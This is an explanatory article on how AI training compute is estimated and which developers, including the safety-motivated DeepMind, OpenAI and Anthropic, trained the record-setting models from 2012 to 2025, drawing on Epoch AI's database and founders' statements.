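# Share of frontier training compute and notable AI models by type of developer

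## How is training compute measured, and which models are counted?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. It is one of the few inputs to AI progress that outsiders can quantify. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the largest public database of AI models, estimates that the training compute of well-known models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. A small number of developers have trained the largest models. They include OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which started out with stated concerns about AI safety, as well as Google Brain, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and several Chinese firms. Each developer's share of the growth bears on whether organisations that worried about AI also sped it up. Estimates of these shares depend on how researchers estimate training compute and which models they include.

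### Operations and powers of ten

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer feeds the model an example, measures how wrong the output is, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with the next example. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP is a count of operations and is easily confused with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote.

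Running one example through a tiny network with 1,000 connections takes about 2,000 FLOP, because each connection needs one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections takes roughly twice as much, another 4,000. Training on a million examples at 6,000 FLOP each takes 6 billion FLOP, or 6 × 10⁹, where the small 9 gives the number of zeros. AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto whose success in 2012 helped start the current AI boom, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the biggest runs of 2025 passed 10²⁶.

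On this scale, an increase from 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations counts the same as one from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ because each multiplies compute by ten, even though the second adds ten times as many operations.

### Two ways to estimate a run

Developers seldom publish a model's total training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez usually cited as *AI and Compute*, did this in two ways that researchers still use.

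The first is to count the operations:

training compute = FLOP to run one example × 3 × number of examples × number of passes through the data

The factor of 3 covers running an example through the network and computing the corrections to its weights. For AlexNet, running one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, or 1.5 billion FLOP. Training used 1.2 million images, 90 times each. Multiplying these rounded figures together, and by 3, gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Amodei and Hernandez give 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

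The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Chips run below their advertised peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed they achieve. AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Two cards running for 5.5 days (475,200 seconds) at an assumed 33% utilisation give 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

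The two results differ by about 6%, which is encouraging because the methods share almost no inputs. The methods agree unusually well for AlexNet, though. For a Google project that automated the search for good network designs, the same appendix lists 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by counting operations and 2.8 × 10²¹ by chip time. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

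Training compute is simpler to count for the language models that dominate the recent record. It takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these only the parameters in that part count.

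Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the institute prefers counting where both methods are possible, because chip time usually requires a guess at utilisation. Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% for large runs, but the measurements collected in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* range from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to a reported 62% for a Google system. Chips also run faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, so the estimate can be off by a factor of four if a paper omits the number format.

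When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from the model's test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. This approach overestimates compute for developers with unusually good methods. To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted the curve it used for leading 2024 language models only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

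### From fifteen systems to 3,700

Amodei and Hernandez chose 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. They found that training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, doubling every 3.4 months.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 "milestone" models going back to 1952 and found slower growth, with compute doubling about every six months since 2010. The difference comes partly from the longer period and partly from the choice of models. From late 2015 they saw a separate group of very large projects whose compute doubled only about every ten months, but they were not confident that the group was distinct. They had picked its members by eye and then found a statistical cut-off that matched.

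To be included, a paper had to describe a system that learns, show experimental results, advance the state of the art and meet a test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onward had not had time to gather citations, so the team used its own judgement for those.

This dataset grew into Epoch AI's database. It held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, and more than 3,700 by 24 November, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Most analyses use one of three subsets.

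| Subset | Current rule | Earlier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | Any one of: over 5,000 citations; training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the costliest model so far if that is more; over a million monthly users; state-of-the-art results; historical significance; comparable importance in the view of Epoch AI's staff | Over 1,000 citations |
| Frontier | Among the ten largest models by training compute at release | Among the five largest |
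| Large-scale | More than 10²³ FLOP | Same |

Sources differ on the citation threshold for notable models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and the main page of Epoch AI's database give 1,000 citations, but the database's detailed documentation now gives 5,000. Anyone who counts notable models per developer needs to know which threshold their data uses. The difference hardly matters for the largest training runs, because any run near the record qualifies on cost alone.

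Epoch AI has also changed its definition of the frontier, which used to be the top five models by training compute. The current definition is wider, so a model that ranked seventh on release now counts as a frontier model, though it did not before. This gives more developers a place at the frontier but does not change who held the record for training compute.

The training compute threshold for calling a model large-scale is fixed, while the compute used to train the largest models has grown. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) began the list of models above the threshold in April 2024 with 81 entries. A year later, the largest estimates in the database were several thousand times the threshold, so the label no longer identifies the leading models.

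### Confidence grades

Each record has a confidence grade. "Confident" means the true figure is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges have been 90% intervals since June 2024, so about one in ten true values should fall outside them.

The grades are harder to interpret when comparing two models than when looking at one, because both estimates can be wrong, and in opposite directions. If the errors follow a bell curve when measured in powers of ten, and the two models' errors are unrelated, the grades imply the following odds that the model with the higher estimate used more compute.

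| Grade of both models | Higher estimate is 2 times the lower | Higher estimate is 10 times the lower |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 77% | 99% |
| Likely | 64% | 88% |
| Speculative | 59% | 78% |

If one Speculative model has twice the estimated training compute of another, it is only slightly more likely than not to have used more. Even with a tenfold lead, there is about a one-in-five chance that the order is wrong. This uncertainty matters most for recent models, since many developers now disclose very little. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative record, with an estimate that relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

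The odds are rough, and in some cases too pessimistic. If the institute assumed the same wrong utilisation for two models, both estimates shift together and their order stays the same. The grade also reflects the least certain of a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more reliable than its grade suggests.

In other cases the grades overstate how reliable an estimate is, because they do not cover outright revisions. In 2024 Rahman and colleagues listed AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ FLOP. A later table from Epoch AI, with entries up to September 2025, gives it 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than 150 times lower. By that figure, training compute rose about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, far less than the 300,000-fold increase in the 2018 analysis.

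### What the data leave out

The database misses models that nobody outside the developer knows about. Rahman and colleagues note that labs may train large models without disclosing them, but could not say how many had. Sevilla and colleagues listed English-language sources as a bias of their dataset, but language is now a smaller problem. Rahman's team searched in 15 languages besides English, and searches on the Chinese engine Baidu for terms such as "trillion parameter" found many large models they had not known about.

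Many known models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI took a version of the database with more than 2,700 models and kept only notable ones from 2010 onward with both a publication date and a compute estimate, which left 428. Estimates are missing more often for some developers than for others. This is the main difficulty in comparing them, because a developer that says little about its models can look smaller than it is. Rahman and colleagues listed 81 confirmed large-scale models and another 86 that might have passed 10²³ FLOP but lacked confirmed details. When they added those 86, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba moved up the ranking of developers.

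The database also leaves out experiments, such as trial runs, abandoned models and tests of new methods. Its figure for a model covers the final training run and any earlier model that the developer built on, and a separate column holds the compute for later fine-tuning. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much spending the database's figures leave out. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went on the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably made up a somewhat larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

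Leaving out experiments may hide a larger share of a leader's compute than of a follower's. A follower can see which methods worked for others, so it should be able to skip some experiments and spend more of its budget on the final run. MiniMax's higher share for the final run fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu leave the question open because their data cover only three companies, with wide error bars on each.

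## Which developers count as safety-motivated?

Epoch AI's database lists the organisation that trained each model but doesn't record why that organisation exists. Anyone comparing safety-motivated developers with the rest has to sort them by hand, and moving one large lab to another group also moves all of its training runs.

A developer counts as safety-motivated if serious danger from advanced AI was one of its founders' reasons for starting it, or for the terms on which they let others control it, and if they made this known in its early years. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic meet both conditions, and "the three labs" refers to them throughout.

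| Group | Developers |
|---|---|
| The three labs | DeepMind up to April 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Google outside DeepMind | Google Brain, the company's own deep-learning team, and Google Research |
| Google DeepMind | The lab that Google formed from DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023; counted in two ways |
| Meta | Meta, formerly Facebook |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's own models |
| Chinese firms | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and others |
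| xAI | Elon Musk's AI company, which dates from 2023 |
| Other firms | Mistral, Nvidia and others |
| Universities | Toronto and others |

Each model counts towards the organisation that trained it, regardless of who supplied the chips or where its authors later worked. AlexNet therefore counts as a university model, even though one of its three authors, Ilya Sutskever, was research director of OpenAI three years later.

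### What the founders said and signed

DeepMind has the weakest documented evidence of a safety motive. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in London in 2010 with the mission to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, which doesn't mention danger. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, its main early backer, Peter Thiel, put in £1.4 million of the £2 million it raised, and had said in 2009 that his biggest fear about self-improving machines was that they would take too long to arrive.

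Legg spoke publicly about his worry at the time. In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers concerned about AI, he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes him as very candid about the risks in that interview. He told TIME that he often brought up those risks, and the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do practically any mental task a person can), to see how people reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers".

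The terms of DeepMind's sale to Google in January 2014 are better evidence, because three accounts of them include a safety condition, though they differ in detail. On the day Google confirmed the purchase, Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. An article on the Oxford Martin School's website quotes Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, who said that Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board, though he had not been privy to the negotiations. Five years after the sale, Hodson described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of such a board. Hodson relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said that all three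 founders sat on the board, and DeepMind refused to discuss the agreement.

In OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned that human-level AI could do damage that was hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly" (OpenAI, 2015). They wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Much of the text, though, is about openness and freedom from financial pressure. The wording of one sentence also differs between copies. On OpenAI's own page, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", while the copy that Conn (2015) posted for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, in *OpenAI Announced*, ends "as is possible safely". Either OpenAI changed the sentence later or it sent out two versions.

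Later documents put safety closer to the centre. An early page from OpenAI's website gives its mission as "to build safe AGI", and the 2016 mission statement that the programmer Simon Willison found in its tax filings includes the aim of helping "the world build safe AI technology". The fullest statement is the 2018 charter, which Clark (2018), then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, attached to testimony before the US Congress that April. In the charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It says it would stop competing with another safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it repeated that it would merge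 with such a project to avoid a race, even if its investors then received nothing.

The charter also explains why an organisation with these fears would train large models. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI turns out, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021. They say they left to build a "safety-first company" from the ground up, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023). This is their own account, two years after the event, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. Vox also describes an unusual arrangement that supports their account, in which the founders were handing control of the company's board to experts with only a limited financial interest in its success. The founders shared the charter's view that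 work on safety requires building advanced models as well as writing papers about them.

OpenAI and Anthropic made building at the frontier part of their plan for safety. A very large training run may show that the plan was bad, but it does not show that their founders were insincere.

### Microsoft and xAI

By 2023 concern about AI had spread well beyond the three labs. That May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not, according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*. Sorting developers by whether their leaders have voiced concern would therefore group Microsoft with OpenAI. Sorting by founding motive separates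 them, because Microsoft was not founded out of fear of AI and was a software company for decades before it trained large models.

xAI is a closer call. Elon Musk invested early in DeepMind, co-chaired OpenAI at its launch and left its board in February 2018. When he described his plans for a new AI venture in 2023, he presented it as the safer path. An AI that cared about understanding the universe, he argued, would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. Read generously, that passes the test. But Musk expected safety to follow from the AI's curiosity, whereas the founders of the three labs thought it needed its own research or its own controls. That is a thin line to draw on, which is why xAI has a row to itself. A reader who accepts Musk's account can add xAI's runs to those of the three labs.

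### Critics of the label

Some critics think Anthropic's concern about AI safety was never sincere. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic frightens people to get rules that suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The commentator Liron Shapira, a harsher critic whom Albergotti cites, also accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried, but calls the company hypocritical for building AI anyway. Clark was presenting OpenAI's charter to Congress three years before Anthropic existed, so it is hard to see the concern as a tactic invented for Anthropic's benefit.

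The better-known criticism concerns what Anthropic has done since. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They include people who rarely agree, such as Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. According to *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers charge that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while pitching that ability to investors as an advantage. They also say that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

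Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years split between it and OpenAI, also criticized both companies, saying they cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Amodei's message on the first day of trading, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, comes closest to an answer. He promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident they are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. He told CNBC that AI now lets the company drive at 200 miles per hour, but that it might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of the surplus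 to build the model in the right way. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that he also called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

He defends the record at more length in an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz examined in the newsletter thezvi. Amodei admits "many mistakes" but says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are workable and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, and that the strategy also draws others into a race for capability. He adds that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set such an example from second place.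 If so, the race to the top does not by itself require the largest training run.

The charges in the statement concern Anthropic's behaviour after 2021, so they could all be true without changing why it was founded. The charge that it weakened its pledges also presupposes that it began with stronger ones.

OpenAI has moved further from its early documents, at least on paper, replacing its charter's principles in April 2026. *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026) counts two mentions of AGI in the new text, down from twelve, and calls the change on competition with rival labs a "180-degree shift". Not For Private Gain's earlier *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's planned restructuring would betray its charitable purpose, and asked that the nonprofit keep control. In the structure that followed, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's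 directors and houses the committee that oversees safety, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Why conduct does not decide the grouping

Developers could be grouped by conduct, for example using the grades in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Because developers' standings change like this, every model would need a grade for the year it was trained, and no such grades exist for most of the period since 2012. The grades are also open to dispute. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers add their own safeguards. Max Tegmark, the institute's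 chair, also signed the statement against Anthropic.

The label "safety-motivated" describes what a developer's founders were trying to do, and doesn't imply that the developer behaved well then or now. The shares are meant to show whether organisations that started out worried about AI ended up speeding it up. If developers were excluded for racing to build large models, the group's share would shrink by definition, and the labs that had strayed furthest from their founding aims would drop out of the count.

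### DeepMind inside Google

A lab's founding motive is a less decisive basis for classifying it after its ownership changes. Google owned DeepMind from 2014, so DeepMind's training runs between then and 2023 could count as Google's, but there are good reasons to count them separately. Hassabis negotiated for DeepMind to operate as a separate entity. It stayed in London and followed his research programme, and five years after the sale Hodson found that Google had "not interfered much". The reported safety agreement is weaker evidence for separating them than it seems, because it covered AGI "whenever it may be created" and so would not have affected how large a model DeepMind trained in, say, 2017.

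DeepMind gradually lost that independence. In 2021 Parmy Olson of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its long campaign for more autonomy had failed, as retold in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. In April 2023, as ChatGPT and Microsoft were putting pressure on Google's search business, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Google DeepMind says it aims for research breakthroughs and "transformative products", with a commitment to responsibility and safety. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he became its chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Three of its engineers told Fortune (2026) that the change partly absorbed the lab into the rest of Google, but a company spokesperson described it as an expanded role for Hassabis.

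A strict reading of the founding test groups the merged lab with Google, because Google created it under commercial pressure. The argument for grouping it with the three labs is continuity, since a founder of DeepMind led the merged lab for its first three years and much of his old staff came with him. Splitting each training run between the two parents would require figures on what each contributed, which Google does not publish.

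The shares therefore need to be calculated twice, once counting Google DeepMind with the three labs and once counting it with Google. In both versions, DeepMind's models up to the April 2023 merger count toward the three labs and Google Brain's count toward Google, so the versions differ only in where they put the merged lab's models, mainly the Gemini series.

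## Who trained the largest models between 2012 and 2025?

Google, not counting DeepMind, had the largest known training run for about six of the nearly thirteen years between June 2012 and February 2025, longer than any other developer. OpenAI and DeepMind each held the record for less than two years, and xAI has held it since February 2025.

In Epoch AI's table of notable models up to September 2025, 24 models from June 2012 onwards used more training compute than every earlier model. Nine came from Google outside DeepMind, three each from DeepMind and OpenAI, two from xAI and one from Google DeepMind. The University of Toronto, the University of Oxford, Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia and the Israeli company AI21 Labs had one each. Anthropic and the Chinese firms had none.

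The list below uses publication dates and includes only the largest model when a developer published several on the same day. At the start of 2012, the largest training run was for a language model from Johns Hopkins University, which used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

| Published | Model | Developer | FLOP | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Jun 2012 | Dropout (ImageNet) | University of Toronto | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | Classifying photographs |
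| 12 Jul 2012 | Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner | Google | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | Finding patterns in unlabelled images |
| 16 Jan 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | Google | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | Predicting words |
| 18 Jun 2014 | SPPNet | Microsoft, with two Chinese universities | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | Classifying photographs |
| 4 Sep 2014 | VGG16 | University of Oxford | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | Classifying photographs |
| 10 Sep 2014 | Seq2Seq LSTM | Google | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | Translation |
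| 3 Dec 2014 | SNM-skip | Google | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | Predicting words |
| 1 Oct 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | DeepMind | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | Playing Go |
| 27 Jan 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind | 1.9 × 10²¹ | Playing Go |
| 26 Sep 2016 | GNMT | Google | 6.6 × 10²¹ | Translation |
| 2 May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Facebook | 8.7 × 10²¹ | Classifying photographs |
| 17 Sep 2019 | Megatron-BERT | Nvidia | 2.2 × 10²² | Reading comprehension |
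| 23 Oct 2019 | T5-11B | Google | 3.3 × 10²² | Many text tasks |
| 30 Oct 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²³ | Playing StarCraft II |
| 28 Jan 2020 | Meena (a tie, not counted in the 24) | Google Brain | 1.1 × 10²³ | Conversation |
| 28 May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | General language model |
| 11 Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 3.7 × 10²³ | General language model |
| 3 Sep 2021 | FLAN 137B | Google | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Following written instructions |
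| 4 Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | General language model |
| 29 Jun 2022 | Minerva | Google | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Mathematics and science |
| 15 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | General model for text and images |
| 6 Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | General model for text and images |
| 6 Dec 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | General model for text, images and sound |
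| 17 Feb 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | General model for text and images |
| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | General model for text and images |

Eight of the 24 beat the previous record by less than 50%, which is well within the margin of error of even a good estimate. Some of the others depend on a single doubtful assumption.

### Universities and Google, 2012 to 2014

At first, a university could set the record with very little equipment. In 2012, a Toronto team tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise its examples. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the run used one graphics card for four days. Oxford's VGG16, in 2014, used four cards for about 15 days.

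AlexNet, the most famous model of the period, never held the record for training compute. Eleven weeks earlier, Google had published a larger run, in which 1,000 machines trained a network for three days on unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos. Parts of the network learned to respond to faces and to cats. Google then trained a language model on DistBelief, its system for spreading one training run over many machines.

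Microsoft and Oxford held the record for a few weeks in the summer of 2014, both with image classifiers. Google then took it back with Seq2Seq, which translated English sentences into French. Its lead author was Ilya Sutskever, who had moved to Google after AlexNet. At the end of 2014 Google published SNM-skip, a language model based on statistics about short runs of words. It used more than five times the training compute of Seq2Seq.

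Seq2Seq's place on the list is uncertain. OpenAI estimated its compute at 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by counting operations and 8.1 × 10¹⁸ by chip time. Epoch AI's figure is about seven times higher. On OpenAI's estimates, Seq2Seq used less compute than VGG16, so Oxford would have kept the record for three months, until SNM-skip, instead of six days. The database may also be missing larger runs from these years, since Epoch AI describes its coverage of 2010 to 2018 as less thorough than its coverage of later models.

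### Go and translation, 2015 and 2016

DeepMind entered the list with two versions of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. The first beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. The second beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, and used five times as much compute. (Its date in the list is that of DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, two months before the match.)

Google answered with a product. GNMT, short for Google Neural Machine Translation, was the system behind a new version of Google Translate. Its figure includes a large guess. OpenAI's analysts knew that Google had trained a research version on 96 graphics cards for nine days, which comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They also knew that the production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data, but went through it once instead of ten times. That implied 10 to 100 times as much compute, and they took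 the middle of the range, a factor of about 32:

96 cards × 777,600 seconds × 8.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.33 × 32 ≈ 6.6 × 10²¹

This matches Epoch AI's figure. The factor could be anywhere in the range, so the true number could be anywhere from 2.1 × 10²¹ to 2.1 × 10²². Even the low figure is slightly above AlphaGo Lee's. With the high figure, GNMT would have kept the record for three years and Facebook's ResNeXt would drop off the list.

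### What happened to AlphaGo Zero

Sources disagree most about 2017. OpenAI's 2018 analysis estimated that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, used 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Rahman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master were the first two models above 10²³ FLOP and used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model.

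Epoch AI's later table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. By those figures, neither model set a record for training compute, and AlphaGo Zero used less than its predecessor, AlphaGo Lee.

Epoch AI's changelog has no entry for the revision. The new figure may leave out the compute used to play the games the network learned from, because it almost exactly matches the compute needed to train the network alone.

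DeepMind trained the larger version of AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days. In that time the program played 29 million games against itself, and DeepMind updated the network 3.1 million times, on 2,048 board positions each time. That is 6.35 × 10⁹ positions. The network has about 80 layers, and each one applies 256 filters, three points wide and three high, at every point of a 19 × 19 board. Evaluating one position therefore takes

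361 points × 9 × 256 × 256 × 80 layers × 2 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The 2 is the usual two operations per connection. With the usual factor of 3 for learning from an example, the training comes to

3.4 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 6.35 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The games cost far more. Before each move AlphaGo Zero looked ahead about 1,600 times, and each look meant evaluating a position. If a game lasted about 200 moves, the 29 million games took

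29 × 10⁶ × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The older estimates are of this size, so the drop from about 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁰ very probably reflects a change in what Epoch AI counts, with each figure reasonable for what it measures. DataHub's March 2026 copy of the database fits this explanation because it has a separate column for compute used to generate synthetic training data.

Before Epoch AI changed its AlphaGo figures, its May 2024 analysis left both systems out of the main fit for the largest models, because most of their compute went on simulating games and they "single-handedly warp the trend". There is also a case for leaving the game simulation out of the compute total. The simulation produced AlphaGo Zero's training data, and the training compute of a language model doesn't include the work of writing its training text, so counting the simulation makes AlphaGo Zero hard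 to compare with other models.

On the other hand, DeepMind needed all of that computation to produce the model, and ran it on its own chips as part of one project. If the purpose is to measure how much computing power a lab was willing to put into a single system, the total should include the computation used for the games. The same problem arises with recent language models, which developers train partly on the models' own attempts at solving problems.

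If the games were counted at OpenAI's figure, DeepMind would have had the largest run from October 2017 until GPT-3 in May 2020, and Facebook, Nvidia, T5 and AlphaStar would drop off the list. At 3.2 × 10²³, AlphaGo Zero would be level with GPT-3. The list above follows Epoch AI's current figure, which gives DeepMind a smaller part in the growth of training compute than the older datasets did.

### Facebook, Nvidia and a busy autumn, 2018 to 2020

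Excluding game-playing systems, the training compute record rose very little in the three years after GNMT. Facebook's ResNeXt, published in May 2018, used only 1.3 times as much compute as GNMT. Facebook trained it on hundreds of millions of Instagram photos, using users' hashtags as labels.

Three models then set new records for training compute within six weeks in the autumn of 2019, and the largest run grew 13-fold. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers train on, published Megatron-BERT to show how to split a language model across many chips. Google's T5, also a language model, used more compute in October. A week later DeepMind set the third record with AlphaStar, which had reached the top rank of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II.

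AlphaStar's training compute is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their list of models above 10²³ FLOP had no game-playing systems after AlphaGo Zero, so AlphaStar was then either below that threshold or missing. Epoch AI's estimate is now just above it, and a calculation from the hardware gives nearly twice that estimate. DeepMind trained 12 agents, each for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPUs, its own AI chips. If each TPU ran at a third of its peak speed of 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the total is 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. On either figure, AlphaStar used more compute than T5 and less than GPT-3.

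The training compute estimates for AlphaStar and Meena, a Google Brain chatbot from January 2020, are the same when rounded to two digits. Meena was the first model at this scale trained to hold a conversation. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that used 2.8 times AlphaStar's compute and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. Every record run since has trained a language model, though the later models also handle images.

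According to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, language models caught up with the largest models of any kind in training compute with GPT-3. Compute for the ten largest language models had been growing much faster than for AI as a whole, from a low base. Around mid-2020, that growth slowed to about fivefold a year, in line with the rest of the field.

### Google's large language models, 2021 and 2022

GPT-3 kept the record for more than a year. The company AI21 Labs then trained Jurassic-1 with an estimated 1.2 times as much compute, but that difference is too small to establish that its training run was larger.

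Three weeks after Jurassic-1, Google published FLAN, a language model further trained to follow instructions. Epoch AI's figure of 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for FLAN looks too high. Google built FLAN on an early version of LaMDA, which has the same 137 billion parameters and is listed in the table at 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, FLAN's figure implies 2.4 trillion training tokens and LaMDA's only 440 billion. Such a large gap is unlikely between two models so closely related.

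Epoch AI seems not to have used the table's current FLAN figure in 2024, when it described Megatron-Turing NLG, a joint model from Microsoft and Nvidia, as record-breaking. Megatron-Turing NLG was trained with 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and came out a month after FLAN, so it could have broken the record only if FLAN had used much less compute than the table now lists.

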